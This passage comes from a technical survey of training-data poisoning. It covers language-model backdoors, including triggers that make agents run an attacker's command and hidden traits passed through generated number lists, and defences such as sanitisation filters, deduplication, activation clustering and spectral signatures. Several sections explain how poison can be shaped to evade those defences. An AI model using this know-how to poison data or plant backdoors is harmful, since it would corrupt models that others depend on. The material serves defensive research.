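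Training aimed at the backdoor worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training cut the rate on Pythia almost to zero. But the examples countered the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a defender who did not know about the backdoor would have no particular reason to include them.

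Souly and colleagues studied only a few simple behaviours and did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that the trend may not continue for models above 13 billion parameters, or for more complex aims such as planting flaws in code. Earlier work found those aims harder to achieve than making a model produce gibberish.

The experiments also began with the poison already in the training data, although getting it there may be the harder part. Anthropic argues that this was always the attacker's main difficulty, because someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could just make that page longer. Graf and colleagues measured how many planted comments survive a developer's filters. They estimate that an attacker would have to post on 100,000 to 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set, which they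 consider feasible with automated commenting.

### When a few hundred documents are not enough

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice, and followed it through post-training. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the attacker's command.

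With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the attack's success rate depended heavily on the trigger. Ordinary text that could turn up in a user's own request triggered the attack on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. For the largest model, the rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string hidden in material that came with the task. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on normal tasks.

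The researchers also tried less poison with the rare-string trigger. The attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.0005% (2,500 documents), and on 0.8% at twenty times that rate. Each figure comes from a single training run, so random variation probably explains why the lower rate had more success. The agent never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a little of the backdoor had survived.

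Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than were in the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. An amount of poison that reliably makes a freshly pretrained model produce gibberish therefore produced only a very weak backdoor in a finished agent. The two experiments differ in the behaviour, the models and the post-training, so comparing them doesn't show which difference made the attack harder. It isn't safe to assume that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor or, given the 93% success rate at 0.1%, that post-training will remove one.

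Attacks that aim for general damage follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a growing share of corrupted tokens and tested them on clean text. They compared each one's perplexity with that of a matching clean model. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The damage therefore depends on the share of poison, and adding clean text reduces it. Under standard smoothness assumptions, a should be 2, so that a rate ten times lower does a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

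Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors, so their result does not contradict the near-constant number. A model's overall quality falls only when it is consistently wrong about ordinary text. But it can learn a response to a rare phrase from the few documents that contain it, because clean text that never uses the phrase does not counteract them.

### Traits hidden in generated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The model that produces the text is the teacher, and the one that trains on it is the student. In an April 2026 paper in *Nature*, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a trait from a teacher's output even when the output is unrelated to that trait.

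*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives a typical example. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained only on the numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too, an effect called subliminal learning. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student may also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

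A person reading the number lists would find nothing wrong, and neither would a filter that looked for mentions of cats. But the lists must differ statistically from those the teacher would have written without its instruction, because otherwise students trained on the two sets would turn out the same on average. A classifier might find the difference, but the defender would need trusted output from the same teacher on the same task for comparison.

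How far attackers could use this is uncertain. Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to start from the same model. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) saw a trait pass to a student when they trained all its parameters, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared as training continued.

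Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim in *Phantom Transfer*, where they adapt subliminal learning into a poisoning attack. They report that it works regardless of which model produces the data and which model trains on it. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. They conclude that defenders should also audit the trained model. However, according to Clarke and colleagues, the paper's main results come from training sets made up entirely of poisoned data, which is a much easier case for an attacker than a few bad examples in a large collection.

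#### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can make this kind of poison work better. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. With this data added, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when a prompt mentioned someone else.

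Longer training does not explain this, because a student trained only on the poisoned lists, for as many steps as the student trained on the largest mixture, still never answered in German.

In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the student has no way to tell which of them goes with the trait. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it connects the trait mostly with the task, which takes up far more of each example. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, and that leaves the name as the explanation. They illustrate this with a simple regression model, in which the student shows a fraction L of the trait when a prompt contains the trigger:

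L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN)).

P is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. q runs from 0, when the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned ones, to 1, when they lack only the trigger and the trait. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to connect the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. Adding any number of unrelated clean examples leaves it at 0.03.

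The effect depended on matching data in the experiments too. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the student never answered in German. The effect also appeared without a teacher, in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. Training on these made the classifier read 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

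In a clean-label backdoor attack, images with the trigger also have correct labels, so the model can learn the label from the picture and ignore the trigger. Turner and colleagues got around this in 2019 by making the natural features harder for the model to use. Clarke and colleagues reached a similar result by adding clean examples, which the victim might well supply.

Dilution helps an attacker only up to a point. With 100,000 clean lists, the student needed about 500 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which is high compared with the pretraining attacks. At very low rates, more clean data weakened the effect again. Apart from the digit classifier, the researchers fine-tuned two small language models on poison they had made themselves, so the results provide little evidence about pretraining.

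They do matter for investigating an alarm. If a defender trains a model on a quarantined batch alone, sees no bad behaviour and releases the batch, mixing it with matching clean data could create the backdoor. That is another reason to train the test model on the batch together with the trusted data it will join. In the German experiment, though, a tester who never mentioned Michael would still have found nothing.

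### What averages miss and counts may find

Suppose the poisoning rate is 0.00016%. By the sample-size formula in the section on comparing batches, even if the poisoned examples lie ten standard deviations from the mean, the defender needs about 35 billion examples in total before the poisoned ones shift the mean by three standard errors.

That rate is a share of tokens, and the largest model in the 250-document experiments trained on 260 billion tokens, so by the formula the defender has enough. But the formula assumes that tokens are independent, and tokens in the same document are not. The poison would also move the mean by only 0.000016 standard deviations, and two clean web crawls would almost certainly differ by more than that.

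Counting documents gives a better idea of the problem. Suppose the 260 billion tokens come from 260 million documents. If k of n documents are poisoned, the poisoning rate is k/n, and the shift in standard errors is

(k/n) × d × √n = kd/√n.

With k = 250 and d = 10, the shift is 0.16 standard errors, far too small to notice. More data makes this shift harder to detect, unlike most shifts, because the number of poisoned documents stays the same as the corpus grows. With four times as many documents, the shift would be 0.08 standard errors.

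Counting a specific phrase, by contrast, can reveal this kind of poisoning. If a phrase normally appears in one document in the corpus and suddenly appears in 251, the increase is obvious. In a corpus four times as large, the count would rise from four to 254, which is still obvious. The gibberish attack depends on this repetition because the model has to see the same trigger many times to learn it.

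The defender does not know which phrase to count, so has to search all of them. They might look for phrases that are absent from older data, appear in a few hundred documents and come from sources with no evident connection. Product names, error messages and copied legal notices would also fit that description. Souly and colleagues similarly note that methods that look for improbable tokens can produce false alarms because real data are full of anomalies. If a search flagged one document in 10,000, the defender would have 26,000 documents to examine, of which at most 250 would be poisoned.

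A more careful attacker would avoid a strange trigger. In agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, the more effective poison was a varied set of ordinary-looking technical documents, and the more effective trigger was a kind of text that real users might write. The researchers conclude that this leaves little for filters to detect. But the backdoor always led to the same command, so that command had to recur across the poisoned documents. A defender might have found it by counting repeated commands and web addresses as well as odd phrases, though the researchers did not test this.

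Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the defender can inspect the poisoned documents after the attacker has committed to them. This advantage is greatest when the poison repeats something the defender can count. It is smaller against a single altered photo of a dog, which repeats nothing, or number lists that carry a hidden trait, which may have no phrase in common.

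## Removing suspicious examples before training

A defender can score every training example by how suspicious it looks, instead of searching for repeated phrases, and remove the most suspicious ones before training the final model. Researchers call this data sanitisation. Filtering 10,000 messages takes 10,000 separate decisions, and each mistake either discards good data or leaves poison in.

### How a sanitisation filter works

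The defender first fits an anomaly score, a formula that rates how unusual each example is. They then choose a threshold, set aside every example that scores above it, and train the model on the rest.

Suppose the email provider has 10,000 new messages, each labelled as spam or legitimate. It calculates the average word counts for each label, measures how far each message is from the average for its own label, and sets aside the most distant 5% under each label. The spam filter then trains on the other 9,500. If the provider used the same distance threshold for both labels, it might discard mostly spam because spam is more varied.

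The 5% is a guess. If 8% of the messages are poisoned, the filter leaves at least 300 of them in place, however good the score is. If none are poisoned, it removes 500 good messages. Quarantining the removed messages takes few resources and lets staff restore them later.

These filters rely on poison looking different from clean data. That assumption is reasonable for attacks meant to do general damage, but weaker for targeted attacks, where one ordinary-looking photo of a dog can be enough for the attack to work.

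### Five anomaly scores

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five scores. In this table, x lists an example's features, such as word counts, μ is the average of examples with the same label, and ν is the average of examples with the other label.

| Score | How the defender calculates it | What it assumes about clean data |
|---|---|---|
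| Distance to the class centre | ‖x − μ‖ | Examples with the same label form one compact group |
| Distance along the line between centres | The size of (μ − ν) · (x − μ) | Only the direction that separates the two classes matters |
| Training loss | How badly a model trained on all the data fits x | The model fits clean examples better than poisoned ones |
| Distance from a low-dimensional subspace | ‖x − Px‖, where Px is the closest point to x in the subspace | A few patterns explain most of the variation |
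| Distance to nearest neighbours | The distance from x to its fifth-closest example | Clean examples have close neighbours and poisoned ones do not |

The first two scores can disagree. A legitimate email full of gardening terms may lie far from the average legitimate email, but those terms have little effect on the score along the line between centres because they do little to distinguish spam from legitimate email. The subspace score works like the traffic detector on the Abilene network, which subtracted the usual patterns and examined the remainder.

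Koh and colleagues credit Cretu and colleagues with introducing the term "data sanitisation" to machine learning in 2008. The 2008 method filtered data on the assumption that an attack would appear only in short stretches of a long collection period, which is not true of slow poisoning.

### Poison designed to pass the filters

In 2018, Koh and colleagues showed that an attacker who plans for all five scores can get past them. They worked with linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight and add up the results. The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender then removed the most unusual 5% of examples under each label. The researchers tested each filter separately and judged each attack by the damage it did against the filter that limited it most.

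About 124 poisoned emails raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% on a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. About 750 poisoned reviews raised the error rate from 12% to 29% on film reviews from IMDB. Image classifiers were harder to attack. The error rate rose from 1% to 8% for telling dogs from fish, and hardly changed for telling handwritten 1s from 7s.

Older attacks that ignored the filters failed. The researchers also adapted a common older method to keep its poisoned examples within the limits of the distance-based filters, but it still could not raise the Enron error rate above 10%. A defender who tested the filters only against those attacks would have thought the spam filter was safe.

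#### Why coordinated examples look normal

The neighbour score is the easiest to evade. If an attacker adds six nearly identical emails, each has five very close neighbours, so all six look normal even if they are unlike any real email. The score works against oddities that occur alone, such as a corrupted file.

Clusters also help the attacker evade two of the other scores. Fitting 124 near-copies of the same email can reduce a model's total loss a lot, so each copy ends up with a low loss. A large enough cluster also becomes one of the patterns that the subspace describes.

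Repeating a few poisoned examples many times need not weaken an attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the classifiers they studied and a filter with fixed limits, copies of two poisoned examples, one for each label, can do as much damage as any varied set of the same total size. The proof requires the filter to accept every point between two points it accepts. Deleting exact copies would stop the simplest version of this attack, but the attacker can make each copy slightly different.

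The distance to the class centre is harder to manipulate, because 3% poison can't move an average very far. The attacker instead stays within the permitted distance and looks for the most harmful position there. This limit is loose when the data has many features. Suppose emails have 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean email then lies about 100 units from the centre (the square root of 10,000), because it differs from the centre by about 1 unit in each feature. A poisoned email at the same distance can differ by 100 units in the one feature the attacker cares about.

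The centre score was still essential, because without some limit on distance the attacker could change the model as much as they liked. The score along the line between centres lowered the error rate by a few more percentage points, while the neighbour and subspace scores added almost nothing.

Filtering by loss greatly reduced the damage when the attacker guessed wrong about the training, whether the defender used a different loss function or went through the data only once. The attacks still worked against the other four filters. Defenders often penalise large weights so that no single example can influence the model too much, but a stronger penalty generally made the Enron spam filter more vulnerable, because the model became worse at fitting both the clean emails and the poison at the same time.

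The attacker in these experiments had big advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data and the test set. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not form a readable sentence, so a person might have spotted them. The researchers did not test neural networks. Even so, they doubt that a better outlier detector would solve the problem, because for many kinds of data an attacker could skew the averages even if the defender knew exactly what normal data looks like.

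### Proving a limit on the damage

A filter that stops known attacks may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do to a linear classifier trained on data that had passed through a given filter. Their filter removed examples that were too far from their class centre, either in overall distance or along the line between the two class centres.

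Let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For any set of model parameters θ, the trained model's average loss on clean data is at most

(average loss of θ on clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example the filter accepts).

This holds because training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data. That total can't be higher than the total for θ, and the loss on the clean data is only part of it. The defender can therefore search for the θ that gives the lowest limit without knowing what the attacker will do.

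Suppose some θ has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.1 on any example the filter accepts. With ε = 0.3, the limit is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.05. Steinhardt and colleagues used a loss function that is at least 1 for each misclassified example, so the error rate could be no higher than 5%.

The calculated upper limit on the error rate was 7% for the handwritten digits and 10% for the dogs and fish, both with ε = 0.3, which means that 23% of all the training data was poison. The strongest attack found caused an error rate of only 4%. The film reviews were much more vulnerable, and an attack at ε = 0.03 raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain about 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which gives an attacker many ways to create poisoned examples that pass the filter.

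These guarantees depend on the dataset being large enough for the loss on training data to match the loss on new data, and on the filter keeping the clean examples that matter to the model. They also require a convex loss function, which neural networks don't have. With a convex loss, training can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest.

The most demanding assumption is that the filter uses the true class centres. A real defender has to estimate them from data that may contain poison. If 3% of the examples under a label are poison lying ten units from the clean centre, the estimated centre moves by only 0.3 units. At 23%, it moves by 2.3 units, and the filter accepts poison it would otherwise have rejected. When Steinhardt and colleagues used centres estimated from the poisoned data, an attack with ε = 0.3 raised the error rate on the digits from 1% to 40%, far above the 7% limit.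 The limits still held for both image datasets at ε = 0.05 or less.

The calculation also needs clean data, which a defender facing a suspect batch may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using it on datasets known to be clean to choose a filter at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

### Comparing with a few verified examples

A defender can avoid estimating the centres from suspect data by comparing new examples only with trusted ones. Many such methods need between a hundred and several thousand verified images, and a single bad image can ruin the comparison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, try to use only 22 verified images, including some known to be poisoned.

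For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, the verified set contains two clean images from each class and two images that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. These 22 images are far too few to train a detector on, so the researchers train a neural network on a different collection, CIFAR-100, to turn each image into 256 numbers so that images of the same kind get similar numbers. They then keep the network fixed and use it to compare every suspect image with the verified ones.

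Let s(j) be the similarity between the suspect image and verified image j, and let g(j) be 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The suspect image's score is

Σ exp(τ s(j)) g(j) / Σ exp(τ s(j)),

where both sums run over the verified images, and the method removes the image if its score is at least 0.5. The constant τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. With τ = 13, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both known poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images scores 0.95. If its similarity to the poisons is 0.6 instead, it scores 0.27 and stays in the training set.

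Han and colleagues added 500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10 using three kinds of clean-label attack, including the feature collision and gradient matching methods described earlier. In every setting, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and removed between 1.5% and 2% of the training data. No attack succeeded in more than one of 20 trials.

This table shows results for gradient matching at the middle of three attack strengths. Deep k-NN removes an image if its label disagrees with those of its neighbours. Meta-Sift removed the 1,000 images it ranked least likely to be clean. EPIC removes images that affect training differently from other images.

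| Filter | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% |

The number of poisoned images found is better evidence of how well a filter works than the attack's success rate. Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. The models trained after filtering were also four to seven percentage points less accurate than the unfiltered one, even when the filter had removed less than half a percent of the images. Some difference in training other than the filtering probably explains part of both drops.

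SAGE was less effective in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

The main practical difficulty is finding the two poisoned images. In a test that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels. If 1% of the images are poisoned and an inspector recognises 14% of those, they have to check about 1,400 images to find two. Wrongly verifying a poisoned image as clean is also a problem, because it would make similar poison look safe. Han and colleagues did not test how much harm this would do.

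SAGE therefore suits a defender who has already found some poison, perhaps while investigating an alarm, and wants to find the rest. It also depends on the poisoned images resembling one another. An attacker who knows about the method could make the images more varied, which would probably weaken the attack, but the researchers have not tested this.

### Filtering large text collections

Nobody can verify a meaningful share of the text that trains a large language model, so developers rely on automatic filters, most of them built to remove junk. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes a typical sequence in which fast rules remove obviously poor documents and lines, the next step checks each document for repetition, and deduplication then removes near-copies across the whole collection.

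In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments that reached the filters passed all three stages. The basic rules let through 28.8% of these pages, the language filter let through 40.4% of those, and the quality filter let through 47.1% of the pages still left.

The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments. If 1% of the pages with comments are poisoned before filtering, about 0.8% still are afterwards, so the filters do little against attacks that depend on the poisoning rate. They do help against attacks that need a fixed number of poisoned documents, because the attacker has to plant about 18 times as many comments to get the same number past the filters.

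Filters that check a document's form are also easy to satisfy, by accident or on purpose. Zhang and colleagues tested text from crawler tarpits, programs that trap AI crawlers in endless linked pages of generated nonsense. Only 16.4% of the text passed the filters at first, but 91.9% passed after the researchers added a full stop to the end of every paragraph. Some common filters discard lines that don't end in punctuation, and the added full stops probably satisfied that rule.

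#### Deduplication

Deduplication takes away one of the attacker's cheapest options, which is to submit the same example many times. To find near-copies, a pipeline typically breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of words and compares the sets:

similarity = (sequences in both documents) / (sequences in either document).

If the similarity is above a threshold such as 80%, the pipeline keeps only one of the two documents.

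Deduplicating whole documents does little against a repeated comment. Graf and colleagues planted comments averaging 37.5 words. If two otherwise different pages of 1,000 words each contain the same comment, they share less than 2% of their sequences, so the pipeline treats them as unrelated. In the experiment, this deduplication made no difference to how much poison survived. Comparing paragraphs instead would catch exact repeats, but an attacker can have a language model word each comment differently. Poison Fountain does something similar, and 98% of the responses that Zhang and colleagues collected from it were unique.

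#### Language models as judges

A language model could in principle check whether a document is true, which the older filters don't attempt. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators and asked them to find defects in Poison Fountain's text and code. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three human annotators agreed with each other at 0.92 on a similar measure. A better model might do well enough to be useful, but running a large one over billions of documents is expensive.

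Checking for errors also can't find poisoned examples that contain no errors. Draganov and colleagues planted hidden traits that some defences failed to stop. One of these defences was a language model judge that was given a description of the attack and the trait it was meant to plant, which is far more information than a real defender would have. Another compared how often each word appeared in the suspect data and in reference data.

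Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them, which removes some poison as a side effect. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting eliminated planted gibberish and repeated instructions. But about two thirds of the planted false claims, such as that one car brand is better than another, survived, because a faithful rewrite keeps a page's claims.

Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments out when extracting text, or filtering them separately from the main page. Stripping them would block this route without anyone having to recognise the poison, but the developer would also lose useful comments, such as corrections to a recipe or answers to a technical question.

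### What filtering costs

A filter that removes a fixed share of the data discards some clean examples whenever that share exceeds the poisoning rate. If 1% of 10,000 messages are poisoned and the provider removes 5%, at least 400 of the 500 removed messages are clean. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, adjusts how much it removes without knowing the poisoning rate. It suppressed a wide range of attacks across 19 test configurations. However, it flags some data even in collections that contain no poison, because a pattern shared by many examples isn't always malicious.

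The good examples that an anomaly filter removes are the most unusual ones, and people with rare needs tend to produce unusual data. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays, 200 of them of children, and filters out the 5% that are farthest from the average. Children's chests are smaller and differently proportioned, so the filter could remove all 200, leaving no X-rays of children in the training data.

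The usual test might not reveal the problem. If the error rate for children rises from 5% to 40% and stays the same for adults, the overall error rate rises by only 0.7 percentage points. To notice, the hospital would have to keep some children's X-rays for testing and measure their error rate separately.

Filters for web text can remove the writing of whole communities in the same way. In the Blu-WERP pipeline, a language filter cut the collection from about 258 million documents to 144 million. A developer who wants an English model may intend that, but the filter used by Graf and colleagues also rejects any page that its language detector scores as less than 65% likely to be English. Pages that mix languages, or use a dialect that is rare in the detector's training data, are more likely to be rejected.

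Choosing the verified examples carefully reduces the number of clean examples removed by mistake. When Han and colleagues chose SAGE's clean images by taking the same number from every class, the method wrongly removed about 200 clean images. When they chose at random, so that some classes might have no verified image, it wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200 and often found less of the poison. The hospital could likewise verify a few children's X-rays and compare other children's X-rays with them.

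To find out whether a filter is worth using, the defender can train a second model after removing the same number of examples at random. Draganov and colleagues included random removal of 10% of the data in their tests for this comparison. If random removal weakens an attack as much as the filter does, the filter's choices are not helping. The defender should also read a sample of the quarantined examples and count how many come from each source, language or group of users. If one group loses far more than its share and the examples look genuine, the defender can restore them before the final training run.

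## Using a trained model to find poisoned examples or limit their effect

Poisoned examples that pass a filter before training may still stand out after a model has learned from them. Suppose an attacker adds photos of stop signs with a small sticker to a set of traffic-sign images and labels them "speed limit". A network trained on this set learns to recognise real speed-limit signs by their numbers and the false ones partly by the sticker, so it gives both the same label based on different features.

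The difference between poisoned and clean images can show up in the network's internal representation of each image. The sticker covers only a few pixels, so it barely affects a comparison of the raw images. But it predicts the false label very well, so training tends to amplify it in the representation. A defender can therefore train a first model on the suspect data, inspect its representations, remove the examples that look poisoned, and train the final model on the rest.

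### Activation clustering

The sticker example comes from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). Their method records the outputs (activations) of the network's last hidden layer for every training example. For each label separately, it compresses each example's activations to about ten numbers, then splits the examples into two groups using the standard k-means method, which puts each example with the nearer of two centres.

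K-means always produces two groups, even if nothing is wrong, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. In clean classes the split was usually fairly even, and never more lopsided than 70/30, while in poisoned classes the smaller group was about as large as the set of poisoned examples added. The silhouette score, which measures how clearly the groups separate, was usually higher for poisoned classes, but the ranges overlapped.

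Chen and colleagues' most reliable but slowest check was to train a new model without the suspect group and then use it to classify that group. The new model assigned the original label to at least 57% of the examples in each clean group, but to at most 5% of those in each poisoned group.

At a 10% poisoning rate, the clustering sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 58.6% when the researchers clustered raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. One group of 479 supposedly negative reviews had "good" and "fun" among its most typical words, so a person could quickly see the problem. However, the poisoning rates were high, and the attackers did not try to evade the method.

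### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example instead of forming groups. For each label, the defender averages the representations, R̄, and subtracts this average from every example's representation, R(x). The next step is to find v, the direction in which the centred representations vary most. Each example's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

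score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains from scratch. The number removed from each class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender thinks possible.

Suppose a class has 95 clean examples, which vary by about one unit in every direction, and five poisoned ones centred 12 units away. The poison moves the average by only 0.6 units, but it raises the variance along the line towards the poison to about 7.8, compared with 1 in other directions, so v points along that line. The poisoned examples score about 130, and almost all the clean ones score below 13.

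Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate nearly all the poison if

(distance between the clean and poisoned averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. At 0.1%, they must be about 77 apart. The method may work with less separation, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

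The researchers typically added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In most cases the method removed all but a few, and the backdoor almost never worked after retraining. The method did worst on the backdoor that the network had learned least well, which worked on 74% of test images before the removal. It missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images in that case. This fits the theory that poisoned images become detectable because the network learns the backdoor.

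The method discards a lot of good data. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. A defender who already knew which class was poisoned could remove images from that class only.

### When poison and clean data stop separating

Both methods soon failed to detect some new attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, a 2019 paper, tested spectral signatures on a class of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers made detection easier by assuming that the defender knew which class to examine, and they removed 135 images. For most of the class pairs they tried, none of the 135 was poisoned.

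Attackers can also design poison to evade these defences. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed attacks that mix poisoned and clean representations. They found that spectral signatures caught only 10% to 13% of the poison and activation clustering caught none. Clustering also missed all the poison in two of six older attacks that were not designed to evade it. Those attacks used 150 poisoned images out of 50,000, far fewer than in the original clustering tests.

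More poison does not always make detection easier. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a test on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the whole dataset poisoned. Poisoned examples made up half of the affected class, so a rule that flags only a small minority group flagged nothing. Spectral scores did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.545, and the paper offers no explanation.

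*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoor examples is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Without such an assumption, a sticker that always appears with one label is a feature useful for predicting that label, like the numbers on a speed-limit sign.

Evidence from language models is also mixed. Four defences that looked for poison in representations failed to stop the Phantom Transfer attack, which hides traits in generated text. But Draganov and colleagues took those representations from a general-purpose sentence model rather than the model trained on the poison. The trained model's own representations might have revealed more.

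### Dropping isolated examples during training

A defender can also compare the gradients of the training examples. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, studied the gradient matching attack, in which altered dog photos push a network's parameters in much the same direction as a fish photo mislabelled "dog" would. When they poisoned 500 of 50,000 images and trained from scratch, only about 8% of the poisoned images caused the attack to succeed.

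The gradient of an effective poisoned photo has to move away from the gradients of other dog photos. The effective poisoned photos also start from different originals, so their gradients differ from one another during training and each becomes isolated.

The EPIC method removes isolated examples while the model trains. After a warm-up period, it selects representative examples in each class, called medoids, so that every example has a gradient close to that of some medoid. An example with a very unusual gradient tends to become its own medoid. EPIC assigns each example to its nearest medoid, drops any medoid that no other example has joined from the training data, and repeats these steps every few passes through the data.

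This table shows results against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. The percentage after EPIC is the share of examples it selects as medoids. Noisy training limits the size of each gradient and adds random noise.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% | 1:18 |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 93.0% | 3:22 |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.9% | 2:33 |
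| Noisy training | 2% | 80.7% | 1:23 |
| EPIC, 10% | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1:50 |
| EPIC, 30% | 0.7% | 87.1% | 1:28 |

EPIC reduced a backdoor attack's success rate from 79% to 12%, but even its mildest version raised the model's error rate from 5% to 7.5%.

It is less clear that EPIC works by finding the poison. In the previous section's comparison of filters, it removed 40% of the data but caught only 60 of the 500 poisoned images, whereas removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 200. The 60 may have included the few effective ones, or losing so much data may have weakened the attack. Yang and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately gives the effective poison similar gradients, though they expected that to be difficult.

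For language models, *GradSentry* (2026) measures how evenly each fine-tuning example's gradient spreads across directions. In its tests, poisoned examples had more evenly spread gradients than clean ones across several datasets, kinds of attack and poisoning rates. The method needs a separate gradient for every example, which can take a lot of memory, and the tests did not cover pretraining.

### Tracing a failure back to the training data

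Suppose a company complains that the email provider's filter has blocked its bid for a contract. The provider can now look for the training messages that caused the failure. Retraining the filter without each suspect message in turn would show which ones were responsible, but it takes a separate run for every message.

Influence functions estimate the effect of adding or removing an example without retraining. According to *IF-GUIDE* (2025), an approximation called EK-FAC makes the calculation practical for language models with billions of parameters. A simpler method compares gradients. Let g(x) be the gradient for a training example, and g(f) the gradient for the failure, treating the wrong answer as if it were correct. One training step on x, with learning rate η, reduces the model's loss on the wrong answer by approximately

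η × g(f) · g(x).

If the result is positive, the example made the wrong answer more likely. The defender adds up each example's results across checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and inspects the examples with the highest totals.

#### Scores that change from run to run

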